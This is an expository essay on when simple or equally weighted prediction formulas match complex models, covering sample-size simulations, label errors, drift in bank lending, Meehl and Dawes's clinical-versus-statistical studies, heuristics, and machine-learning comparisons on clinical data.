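With very few cases, equal weights have another advantage, which is that they can leave all the data for testing. Minimally Sufficient argues that evaluating a model matters more than fitting it, so scarce data should go to the test first. A school that takes the direction of each feature from experienced staff can use all 200 records to test whether the equally weighted sum predicts well.

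Tree ensembles have no fixed list of weights, so it is harder to say how many cases they need. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, measured the number needed by simulation. They started with records of 217,216 patients admitted to hospital with acute coronary syndrome, of whom 6.3% died there. They fitted a model to all the records, treated its probabilities as the true ones, and used them to simulate which patients died. They then fitted several kinds of model to small samples and checked how far each one's estimates were from the true probabilities. Because they set the true probabilities, they could vary which method those probabilities favoured.

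When the true probabilities came from a logistic regression with ten features, a logistic regression fitted to 1,182 patients was off by 1.6 percentage points on average. Boosting, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, was off by 2.8 points. Even with 15,105 patients, boosting was slightly less accurate than logistic regression was with 1,182. When the true probabilities came from a boosting model, the two methods tied at 1,182 patients, and boosting became clearly more accurate as the samples grew.

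In the most informative case, the true relationship matched none of the methods and included interactions between every pair of features. Plain logistic regression cannot represent those interactions, yet it was more accurate than boosting with 1,182 and 2,005 patients. Boosting matched it at 4,225 patients, with about 266 deaths in the sample, and was only slightly better at 15,105, with an average error of 2.2 points compared with 2.4 for logistic regression.

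When the true model matched the method, boosting needed two to three times the sample recommended for logistic regression to reach a given accuracy. Random forests, which average many trees grown on random parts of the data, missed the target even with twelve times the recommended sample. That result may be too harsh on forests, because the software estimated each patient's risk as the share of trees that predicted death, which was zero for most patients. But *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which random forests sometimes needed over 20 times as many outcome events per feature as logistic regression. It also cites a review in which 73% of clinical models based on logistic regression had fewer cases than the recommended minimum, which suggests that many developers would have far too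 few for a random forest.

### Errors that remain with any number of cases

All of this assumes that the records are correct and that future cases resemble past ones. If either assumption fails, a larger sample makes the model's estimates more precise but does not remove the resulting bias.

**Wrong outcomes.** Suppose clerks record 5% of outcomes wrongly, in both directions and regardless of the features. A person with a true risk $p$ then has a recorded risk of $0.95p + 0.05(1-p)$, and a flexible model with unlimited data learns this recorded risk perfectly. A surgeon who chooses more extensive surgery at an estimated risk of 10% would then be choosing it at a true risk of 5.6%. Hand derives the general formula and notes that such errors do no harm when the threshold is 50%. They also leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but they shrink the differences in risk between patients, which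 makes the finer structure harder to estimate. Hand advises keeping to simpler models in this situation.

Errors that depend on the features are worse. If one clinic often fails to record a complication, a model that uses the clinic as a feature will underestimate the risk for that clinic's patients. Hu and colleagues warn that a more complex model cannot fix errors in the data and may amplify them.

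Mistyped or badly measured inputs limit a model's accuracy, however many cases the developer has. If half the variance of a recorded test score is measurement error, a score that would have explained 16% of the variance in an outcome if measured perfectly explains only 8%. The best weights also depend on how much error the data contain, so weights fitted to the development data are no longer the best ones if staff at the deployed site enter data more or less carefully.

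**Outcomes seen only for some people.** A lender learns whether applicants would repay only if it accepts them, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose loan officers accepted people with low incomes only when they had some other reassuring trait, such as a long history with the bank, that nobody entered in the database. The low-income borrowers in the records will have repaid well, so a model trained on those records may predict that low-income applicants in general are safe. If the lender then accepts them in general, it will lose money. Training on another million loans accepted the same way would only reinforce the error. Testing the model on past loans would not reveal it either, because those loans went through the same selection.

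Hand describes an exception in which selection does no harm if it depended only on features that the model has, those features include everything that predicts the outcome, and the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship between the features and the outcome. Flexibility helps meet the last condition, but Hand thought only "a brave person" would claim to have met all three.

The outcome a model predicts may be defined arbitrarily. Lenders commonly count a customer as having defaulted after three months of missed payments, but they could reasonably switch to four if the economy changed. Hand quotes a far more elaborate definition for credit cards, in which a "good" account must be at least ten months old, have been active in six of the last ten months, include purchases of over $50 in at least three of the past 24 months, and have been 30 days late no more than once. A model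 can exploit quirks of such a definition that disappear when someone revises it. Lenders often can't recompute the old outcomes under the new definition because they haven't kept the underlying figures. Hand doesn't claim that simple models always perform better after a revision, since that depends on how the definition changes.

### Why a tree's lead did not last at a UK bank

Hand's clearest evidence on population drift comes from 92,258 customers of a large British bank who took out unsecured 24-month personal loans between January 1993 and November 1997. Each record has 17 features, and 8.86% of the customers turned out to be bad risks. Hand built two models, a classification tree and a linear discriminant rule, using every second customer among the first 5,000. He then tested both on the customers skipped in that group and on every second customer after that, up to the 60,000th. He scored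 them by a misclassification cost that gave more weight to errors on the rarer bad customers.

The tree had the lower cost at first, but its lead began to shrink as the customers changed. This did not become clear until around the 40,000th customer.

The bank could not have used the tree on those early customers, because it takes 24 months to find out whether someone has repaid a 24-month loan. To collect 5,000 complete outcomes, the bank would have had to wait until two years after it accepted the 5,000th customer, and by then it was considering roughly the 40,000th. The tree would have gone into service about when its advantage was starting to shrink. In an ordinary test, with development and test cases from the same months, the tree would have performed better.

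Lenders update their models every few months, but this delay remains because the newest complete outcomes are always two years old. A bank could shorten the delay by using early defaults and statistical methods that account for loans still running.

The study covers one bank and one kind of tree, and Hand compares smoothed curves without giving their margins of error. The tree's advantage over the linear rule shrinks, but the tree does not become clearly worse. The argument about timing applies more broadly, wherever outcomes take years to arrive and the population changes in the meantime, as with reoffending or dropping out of school.

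More recent evidence is mixed. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, trained models on older loans from the American lender LendingClub and tested them on later ones. A neural network's AUC fell by 0.039 and a boosting model's by 0.020, while the AUC of a logistic regression with eight features rose by 0.020. In a second test, on 68,546 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019, a neural network's AUC for predicting death fell from 0.954 to 0.760, still above that of a simple logistic regression, which barely changed (0.733 to 0.739).

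In the intensive-care result, the network still ranked later patients better than the logistic regression, at 0.760 against 0.739, so a hospital that cared only about ranking should have preferred it. Lukas counts the result as a win for simplicity because the logistic regression was more stable. But the network's fall from 0.954 exaggerates the effect of drift, because 0.954 was its score on its own training data. Part of the fall reflects overfitting that would have appeared on new patients from the same year. A buyer should compare the two models' performance on later cases.

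### When weak features are cheap to include

Defenders of complex models can fairly reply to the arithmetic of estimation error that few modern developers use plain least squares. Most use regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, and lasso regression penalises their absolute values. The penalty pulls every weight toward zero, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

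Some shrinkage always helps in principle. For a single feature whose true weight is $\beta$ and whose least-squares estimate has variance $\sigma_b^2$, the psychologist Richard Darlington showed in 1978 that the best multiplier for the estimate is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+\sigma_b^2/\beta^2}$$

which is always below 1. De Rooij and colleagues give a version in terms of sample size. For a feature that correlates at 0.2 with the outcome, it gives a multiplier of 0.66 with 50 cases and 0.98 with 1,000.

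In the school example, with 200 pupils and uncorrelated features, multiplying all the fitted weights by 0.64 raises the variance explained from 6.5% to about 9.6%. That is still below the 11.7% explained by an equal-weight sum whose scale also has to be estimated. Shrinking the weights toward each other instead of toward zero works better, and explains about 12.5% with the ideal amount of shrinkage. De Rooij and colleagues used this kind of shrinkage to predict symptoms of depression from a questionnaire about how people regulate their emotions, and found that it reduced prediction error. Equal weights are therefore a useful starting point even for a developer who intends to depart from them.

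Regularisation works because it assumes something about the true weights. Mourtada proves that, when the true relationship is linear and nothing else is known about the weights, no method has a better worst case than least squares. The guarantees for ridge regression depend on how the features correlate and how large the true weights are, but not explicitly on the number of features. A hundred overlapping measures of a patient's health may therefore add little more error than a handful would, provided that the outcome depends on what the measures have in common. If the signal lies in small differences between them, ridge's penalty on large weights will remove much of it.

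A penalty also has limits when cases are very scarce. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses ridge regression to predict AI models' scores on a full benchmark from their answers to a subset of the questions. The method still worked with fewer models than questions, but its advantage over other methods shrank as the ratio of models to questions approached zero.

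However, a model with more parameters than cases can still predict well. *Double Descent* (2024) gives an example in which prediction error rises sharply when a polynomial becomes just flexible enough to pass through every data point, then falls sharply for a larger polynomial of the correct form, even though that polynomial has more terms than there are observations. But nobody knows the correct form for a model of reoffending or school absence.

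Pretraining can also reduce the harm from added flexibility. The developer starts with a model already trained on a large body of other data and uses the local cases only to adjust it or to give it examples. This lowers variance if the other data resemble the local problem, but adds bias if they don't. Lukas argues that large pretrained models do well where the rules are stable and data are plentiful, as in predicting protein shapes.

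A very large sample nearly eliminates the problem without any special method. With 100,000 relevant cases and $\sigma^2$ at 0.85, even 1,000 features add only about 0.85 percentage points of variance in total. A national lender or health system can therefore include features that would make a single school's model much less accurate.

The reply therefore holds when the development cases have accurate outcomes, come from the population the model will score, and are numerous enough for the structure it has to learn. The weak features must also contain some signal. Regularisation gives limited protection against drift, because developers usually choose the strength of the penalty by testing on held-out cases from the same period. If the population later changes, that penalty may be too weak. A developer can check this by choosing the penalty on earlier cases and testing the model on later ones,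 with a gap between them as long as the outcome takes to arrive.

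## Studies comparing judges, formulas and equal weights

The earliest evidence on how simple a formula can be comes from studies that compared formulas with people. People often merge three separate claims from these studies: formulas predict better than expert judges, equal-weight sums predict better than expert judges, and equal-weight sums predict as well as formulas with fitted weights. The evidence for the first claim is by far the strongest, but it does not show how complex a formula needs to be.

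### Gathering facts and combining them

In his 1954 book, Meehl separated gathering facts about a person from combining them into a prediction. A formula can use a psychiatrist's impression of a patient as an input, and a psychiatrist can make a prediction from test scores alone. Because Meehl was asking only about the combining, a fair comparison had to give both methods the same facts. It also had to ensure that the formula's success did not come from chance patterns in the cases used to test it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, add that later researchers often broke the rule about equal facts, usually by giving the clinician more.

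In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, pathologists rated biopsy slides from 193 patients on nine features they thought relevant, and then rated the disease's overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had noticed relevant features but lost that information when they combined them into an overall rating. The comparison is a little unfair to the pathologists, because they were rating severity, not survival time.

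Even vague impressions can be useful inputs to a formula. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the length of the illness to whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", and Wittman chose their weights by judgement from earlier studies. Grove and Meehl (1996) give results for five groups of patients in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Across all five groups, the scale predicted correctly for 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for 45%. The staff did worse even though a staff meeting also decided how well each patient had done.

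Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later concluded that the exception contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.

Many of the other results were also close to ties. In 1936 Henry Chauncey compared a formula with three members of the freshman dean's office at Harvard, who predicted the grades of 100 students. All four sets of predictions correlated with the grades at between 0.60 and 0.70, and the formula came second. Theodore Sarbin compared counsellors at the University of Minnesota with a formula that used only high school rank and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both of those, plus further tests, an eight-page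 questionnaire and an interview with each student. For women, the counsellors' predictions correlated with grades at 0.69 and the formula's at 0.70. For men, the correlations were 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the formula. Meehl reported no significant difference between the methods, but Grove and Meehl later described the difference for men as significant.

The review also included Burgess's parole study. Meehl gave its size as 1,000 men, but Grove and Meehl corrected this to 3,000, with 1,000 from each of three prisons. By Meehl's figures, which may use a lower cutoff than Recht's, Burgess's sum was right for 76% of the men it predicted would succeed on parole and 69% of those it predicted would fail. By these figures, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the sum at predicting success and clearly worse at predicting failure.

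Meehl thought it was too early to generalise as broadly as Sarbin had. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis. Meehl knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested their formulas on the same cases they used to fit them.

### Two large meta-analyses

Meehl's book prompted many more comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour, containing 617 separate comparisons. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%.

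Grove and Meehl took the median difference between formulas and clinicians within each study and converted it to a common scale. They counted a method as better only if it led by at least 0.1 on that scale, which is roughly the gap between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By this standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. The eight studies that favored clinicians had no obvious features in common.

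Chance cannot explain why formulas did better in 64 studies and clinicians in only 8. It could easily account for the results of individual studies with few cases, but it would favour clinicians as often as formulas. The formulas never had more information than the clinicians, who in most of the studies had all of the formula's inputs and more. The clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview.

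Still, nearly half the studies were ties, so the evidence that formulas do at least as well as judges is much stronger than the evidence that they do better. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because a formula usually costs less. That is reasonable if the inputs are already on file, but less reasonable if an institution has to pay trained staff to rate 30 items per patient.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006 from 67 studies spanning 56 years. In their most stringent set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than judges. Grove and colleagues had found that the formulas' advantage was consistent across tasks and types of judge, but in this study accuracy varied with what was being predicted, where the data came from, the type of formula and the amount of information available.

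Formulas may have less of an advantage in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers studies that applied a diagnostic rule and a doctor's judgement to the same patients. The rules were rarely better. Usually one method cleared more patients of the disease but missed more cases, and the reviewers think that rules and doctors mostly differed in where they set the threshold. If so, many of these studies are weak evidence of which was better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A hospital would need to compare the two at the same number of missed cases, or decide how many unnecessary tests it would accept to avoid one missed case.

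In Grove and Meehl's data, formulas in which one feature changes the effect of another did better on average than formulas without such interactions, but most of that difference came from a single very large study. Without that study, the gain was about two percentage points in the share of correct predictions. Formulas with fitted weights also did better than unweighted sums of raw scores, but this is not a fair test of equal weights, because equal weighting requires features to be on a common scale and raw scores are not.

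### Dawes's table, row by row

Dawes brought judges, equal weights and fitted weights together in one table, using five comparisons that he and Bernard Corrigan had summarised in 1974. The figures are correlations between the predictions and what happened:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
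| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

A researcher builds a "model of a judge" by fitting a regression to the judge's predictions, then uses the regression in the judge's place. Dawes and Corrigan made their random-weight formulas by giving each feature the correct direction and a weight of random size, and they averaged the results of 10,000 such formulas for each comparison. "Cross-validated" means that the researchers fitted the regression's weights on one set of cases and measured its correlation on another.

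Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used the 11 scores of a personality test, the MMPI, to predict which of 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed as psychotic and which as neurotic. Equal weights did somewhat better than the average psychologist, but regression did much better than either, explaining 21% of the variance compared with 12% for equal weights. This agrees with the break-even formula for estimation error. The best weights were far from equal, so regression needed only about 8 patients per feature to match equal weights, and the study had 78.

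**Student grades.** The next two rows use the same 90 psychology graduate students at Illinois and the same 10 features, including test scores, college grades and ratings by other students. Only the judges differ, with 80 graduate students from Illinois in one row and 41 from Oregon in the other, so the figures for equal weights and regression are a single result repeated in both rows. Equal weights were ahead by 0.03, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with 90 students. Still, regression, which had only nine students per feature, gained nothing from fitting the weights.

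In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and greyness, and were told the correct value after every trial. The experimenters calculated the value by multiplying these dimensions in pairs and adding the three products. The formula consists entirely of interactions, yet the sum of the dimensions correlated with it at 0.97. A sum can correlate this highly because increasing any one dimension always raises an ellipse's value, whatever its other dimensions. The example has no noise and only three features, so it doesn't show how much data a real model would need.

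In all five rows, the models of the judges predicted better than the judges. The usual explanation was that a regression keeps a judge's policy but removes day-to-day inconsistency. However, random weights did as well as the models of the judges or better in three rows, and nearly as well in the first, which casts doubt on how much the policy was worth. The judges knew the direction of each feature but apparently had little other useful knowledge of the weights.

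Equal weights did better still. The average of a great many randomly weighted formulas is in effect the equal-weight sum. If each formula is standardised, this average has the same covariance with the outcome as the formulas have on average, but a smaller standard deviation, because their differences partly cancel. Dividing the same covariance by a smaller standard deviation gives a higher correlation.

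Dawes knew of one published study in which models of judges did not beat the judges. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of them 72%. Many of the ratios had a few extreme values, and when Lewis Goldberg rescaled them and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models did better than their officers. The original result therefore seems to have come from badly scaled ratios. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, got 80% right, but with 60 firms that is only about one firm more than the 78% that regression achieved in other studies. That ratio also had the advantage of being chosen from the five after the outcomes were known.

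The table supports the claim that equal weights predict better than the average judge, since they did so in every row. It gives less support to the claim that equal weights match fitted weights. Only three separate data sets allow that comparison, and in the largest of them fitted weights predicted much better.

### How much the Oregon admissions result can bear

Equal weights have their largest lead over regression in the row on Oregon faculty ratings. Dawes followed 111 graduate students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated the students they knew well enough on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes tried to predict these ratings from each student's Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's college.

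The professors on the admissions committee appear to have predicted the later ratings far less accurately than an equally weighted sum of three numbers. Their original ratings correlated with the later ones at 0.19, compared with 0.38 for the regression and 0.48 for equal weights. Squared, these correlations correspond to 4%, 14% and 23% of the variance.

The committee's correlation of 0.19 is imprecise, though, because its rating scale changed slightly from year to year and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the results of both formulas. The comparison also covers only students the committee had admitted. Applicants it rated poorly never received a faculty rating, so the committee had to distinguish among people it had already judged to be good. The formulas had the same problem to a lesser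 degree, because the committee had not selected students directly on the formulas' scores.

The lead of equal weights over regression is also uncertain. Dawes calculated the regression's weights from half the students, about 18 per feature. If the best weights explain about 27% of the variance among such students, as the figures for the full sample suggest, estimation error should reduce the regression's correlation only to about 0.49, which is no worse than equal weights. A correlation measured on about 55 students has a standard error of about 0.1, so the reported 0.38 may reflect an unlucky split. It is safer to conclude that fitting the weights brought no visible gain, as with the Illinois grades.

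A dean who read these results dismissed both methods because doubling a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 still leaves almost nothing. Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and that people have no reason to assume the other 84% is predictable. Much of what affects students happens after the admissions decision, such as joining a research group that falls apart, and the outcomes that any risk model predicts also depend on later events. A low correlation is a reason to look for better information, but not to believe that a committee or a more complex formula already has it.

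### Better judges and missing facts

Critics of these studies often say that better judges would have beaten the formulas. A university vice-president told Dawes that he had used poor judges. Some judges did beat the simplest formulas. Five of the 29 psychologists in the MMPI study predicted better than equal weights, though none predicted better than regression. Nine of Libby's 43 loan officers did better than the single ratio. None of the Illinois judges of student grades did better than equal weights.

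An institution would also have to know in advance who its good judges are. Meehl pointed out that the best of a group may just be the luckiest, so researchers would need to follow the same clinicians over time. In a study by Melton that Meehl reviewed, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students after interviews of 45 minutes or more. Three counsellors were more accurate than a formula with two features, but none significantly so. The weaker counsellors did as well as the better ones when they could consult the formula's predictions.

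Another objection is that a formula misses rare but decisive facts. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday evening because he usually does, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But people who are free to overrule a formula tend to do so too often. When Melton's counsellors adjusted the formula's predictions, they were less accurate than the formula, although the result was of borderline significance. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a rule that correctly picks baseball's most valuable player 70% of the time, by choosing the candidate whose team finished higher. Both experts and non-experts did worse than the rule, and the experts did worst, apparently because they used it less. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have tested combining formulas with human judgment in only a few settings.

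Dawes ran a similar test on his own admissions committee. He had found that a cutoff based on grades and test scores would have eliminated 55% of the applicants the committee rejected, without losing anyone it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cutoff, but he secretly included any below it who seemed to have special strengths. No one noticed, and none of those applicants was rated high enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, the committee could find someone above the cutoff with a comparable strength. This is good evidence that the cutoff saved work without changing the committee's decisions. It isn't evidence about how well the rejected applicants would have done, since they never enrolled.

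The objection about missing facts is strongest where an expert can see things that nobody has coded. In a 1989 study by Brannen and colleagues, a specialist who had examined intensive care patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on recorded measurements. The specialist's advantage may have come from gathering information. Dawes and colleagues suggest coding what the expert notices and adding it to the formula. They also report that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than clinicians.

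Extra information does not always improve a person's predictions. Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers in Pennsylvania met prisoners being considered for parole and rated how likely they were to reoffend, among other things. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of those released failed on parole within a year, and none of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any of the outcomes. A formula with three features (type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22. As with the Oregon committee, researchers could follow only the people who were released, which put the interviewers at some disadvantage. But the board released 85% of the prisoners, so this probably explains little of the interviewers' failure. Both correlations are low, and a parole board would be wrong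 to treat even the formula's predictions as firm.

### Rules that use one reason

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues went further than Dawes and asked whether a rule could ignore most of the features. Their best-known rule, take-the-best, is used for questions such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. It ranks the features by validity, meaning how often each one points to the right answer when the two schools differ on it. If the most valid feature is attendance and one school has worse attendance, the rule picks that school and uses no other feature. If attendance is the same, it moves on to the next feature.

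Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best and other simple rules with multiple regression in 20 settings, from school dropout to the fertility of fish. On new cases, the simple rules predicted about as well as regression and sometimes better. *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes the comparison.

A later test used 63 data sets, each with between 13 and 601 objects to compare. Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, trained each method on half the objects in a data set and had it compare pairs from the other half:

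| Method | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Classification tree | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| One feature alone | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Tallying is a form of equal weighting that counts how many features favour each of two objects. It came last here, but it was generally the most accurate method when there were very few training examples. Regression had therefore overtaken it even though no data set had more than about 300 objects for training. Tallying is cruder than the equal-weight sums in Dawes's table because it ignores how much the two objects differ on each feature, so its last place does not show that standardised sums would have done as badly.

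The rules need so few examples because the direction of a feature is easy to learn. Suppose a feature points to the right answer with probability $p$, and a developer infers its direction from a single pair of objects. The inference is right with probability $p$, in which case the feature will be right about the next pair with probability $p$. If the inference is wrong, the feature is used backwards and will be right with probability $1-p$. The expected accuracy on the next pair is therefore

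$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For a feature with $p = 0.7$, the expected accuracy is 0.58, which is 83% of the feature's maximum accuracy. No other value of $p$ gives a noticeably lower percentage. Two more pairs raise the expected accuracy to 0.61. A regression also has to estimate the sizes of the weights, which takes far longer.

A rule using only one feature came within 1.3 percentage points of logistic regression, and take-the-best was often almost the same as that rule. If the most valid feature is a measurement such as income, two people seldom have the same value, so take-the-best rarely uses another feature to compare them.

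The regression in this test had no penalty on its weights, and a regularised regression would probably have matched tallying with fewer cases. Minimally Sufficient describes equal weights as an extreme form of regularisation. If a penalty pulls standardised weights toward each other, a very strong penalty produces equal weights and a very weak one produces ordinary regression. A developer can then move gradually from equal weights toward fitted ones as cases accumulate, so there is no single sample size at which one method overtakes the other. But choosing the penalty also takes data, and a developer with only a few dozen cases may choose so badly that the regression predicts worse than the equal-weight sum.

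## Machine learning against simpler models across many datasets

Computer scientists, like psychologists, have found that a single feature can predict well. In 1993 Robert Holte compared one-feature rules with C4.5, then a leading program for building classification trees. His program, 1R, takes each feature in turn, divides its values into ranges and predicts the most common outcome in each range. It then keeps the feature whose rule is most accurate. On most of his data sets, 1R was only about 3 percentage points less accurate than C4.5. Machine learning researchers have since compared simple and complex models on many data sets, and the results depend heavily on the kind of data the features come from.

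### Early comparisons, 1993 to 2006

Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, recalls that the 1993 result caused a stir because nobody had suspected that the first level of a tree could account for most of its accuracy. He also reports results for trees with a second level, where the value of the first feature determines which feature the tree uses next. Across 15 data sets, using one feature raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 percentage points over always predicting the most common class, and the second level added another 5.4. The second level reduced accuracy on four data sets, three of them medical.

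Some data sets were large exceptions to these averages. On a data set of chess endgames, predicting the most common class was right 52% of the time, a one-feature rule 66% and a two-level tree 87%. The second level also added at least 15 percentage points on labour contracts and on DNA sequences. A single feature of a chess position is not much use because its implications depend on the rest of the board. Holte recommends starting with the simplest rule and moving to a more complex one only if the simple one proves unacceptable. The chess result is a reason to try the more complex one anyway, because the simple rule's 66% accuracy gives no sign that 87% is possible.

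Which model is better can also depend on the cost of each kind of error. Holte found that, on Japanese credit records, 1R and C4.5 had the same expected cost when the two kinds of error mattered about equally overall. C4.5 had the lower expected cost when one kind mattered more, and 1R did when the other kind mattered more.

Hand similarly compared linear discriminant analysis, which uses a weighted sum, with the best published result he could find for each of ten randomly selected data sets. He measured how much each method improved on always predicting the most common class, then calculated linear discriminant analysis's improvement as a share of the best method's. The share ranged from 85% on the diabetes data to 100% on two other data sets, with a median of about 95%. The comparison favored complex methods, since the best of many published results is probably partly due to luck.

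Such shares can hide real gains, so it helps to count errors as well. The best methods beat the weighted sum by the most on Satimage, Vehicle and Segmentation, with 75, 71 and 69 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. The features in all three come from pictures: satellite images, outlines of vehicles and outdoor photographs. On the three medical data sets, the best methods' leads were 23, 12 and 0 errors per 1,000. Ten data sets are only weak evidence, but later research has found the same difference between pictures and medical tables.

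### The 2019 review of clinical models

The best-known later comparison is in medicine, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019). It covers 71 studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that developed both logistic regression and machine-learning models for the same clinical outcome. These studies provided 282 pairs of AUCs.

They then checked whether each comparison was fair. A comparison counted as low-risk only if the researchers had clearly validated both models without bias and had used the same candidate features, preliminary feature selection, handling of continuous measurements, and correction for rare outcomes for both. In the 145 low-risk comparisons, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better. The review gives differences on a logarithmic scale, but the average lead in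 these high-risk comparisons would put machine learning at an AUC of about 0.81 if logistic regression had 0.75.

At the same starting point of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval around the average difference of zero puts machine learning between about 0.71 and 0.78. The review is therefore good evidence against a large average advantage, but it cannot rule out one of 0.03, which is as large as many of the gains in more recent studies. It also doesn't prove that bias caused machine learning's lead in the comparisons at high risk of bias, since those studies may have differed in other ways. Bias is a plausible cause, though. Validation was unclear or potentially biased in 48 of the 71 studies, often because the researchers had chosen features or settings using all the data, including the test cases.

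Hu and colleagues criticise the review for comparing only AUCs, but 56 of the 71 studies did not address calibration and only one assessed clinical usefulness, so there was little else to compare. They also point out that the review did not examine possible reasons why results differed between studies, such as sample size or how carefully researchers had tuned their models.

The review's machine-learning models were also weak by current standards. Single classification trees were the most common method and performed worst. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used only one hidden layer. The median study had eight outcome events per feature, far fewer than flexible methods usually need. But the logistic regression models could have been better too, since only seven studies checked for curved relationships and 63 did not mention interactions.

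Hu and colleagues think logistic regression suits clinical tables because they tend to be small and noisy, with a yes-or-no outcome and a few features that doctors already consider meaningful. Most of those features have roughly linear effects. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded studies that made predictions from individual images or signals or used very high-dimensional data, so their result applies to ordinary clinical tables. Most data on parole, school attendance and credit take the same form.

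### Larger samples and newer methods

Several recent studies test whether the result holds with more patients and newer models. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that predict the outcome of heart surgery. In a British registry of 227,087 patients, boosting and random forests predicted death in hospital with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, a logistic regression that surgeons already use, with the same preoperative features. The new models were no better calibrated, and the investigators judged their clinical impact modest.

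Complexity may not account for all of that 0.01. The investigators fitted the new models to British patients, whereas EuroSCORE II's weights came from about 22,000 patients in 43 countries, so refitting a logistic regression to the British registry might have closed part of the gap. In another of the studies, with 8,493 patients, logistic regression had the highest AUC of the five methods tested.

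Newer methods use the whole medical record, which contains thousands of dated codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of doing this on EHRSHOT, a public set of records from Stanford's hospitals.

In the simplest method, they grouped the codes into 388 categories of diagnosis and drug, then counted how often each appeared in the past year and how often before that. They gave the counts to LightGBM, a boosting program, or to TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. TabPFN can make predictions for a new table without further training.

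The second approach used CLMBR, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) pretrained on sequences of medical events. In the third, a language model summarized each patient's record, and a smaller text model made a prediction from the summary. The table shows the best AUC for each approach, with one prediction per patient at the earliest available visit.

| Outcome | Counts | Pretrained transformer | Language-model pipeline |
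|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay of 7 days or more | 0.816 | 0.795 | 0.811 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.844 | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.776 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.917 | 0.859 | 0.861 |
| Hypertension | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.682 |
| Heart attack | 0.766 | 0.718 | 0.770 |
| High blood lipids | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
| Lupus | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.837 |

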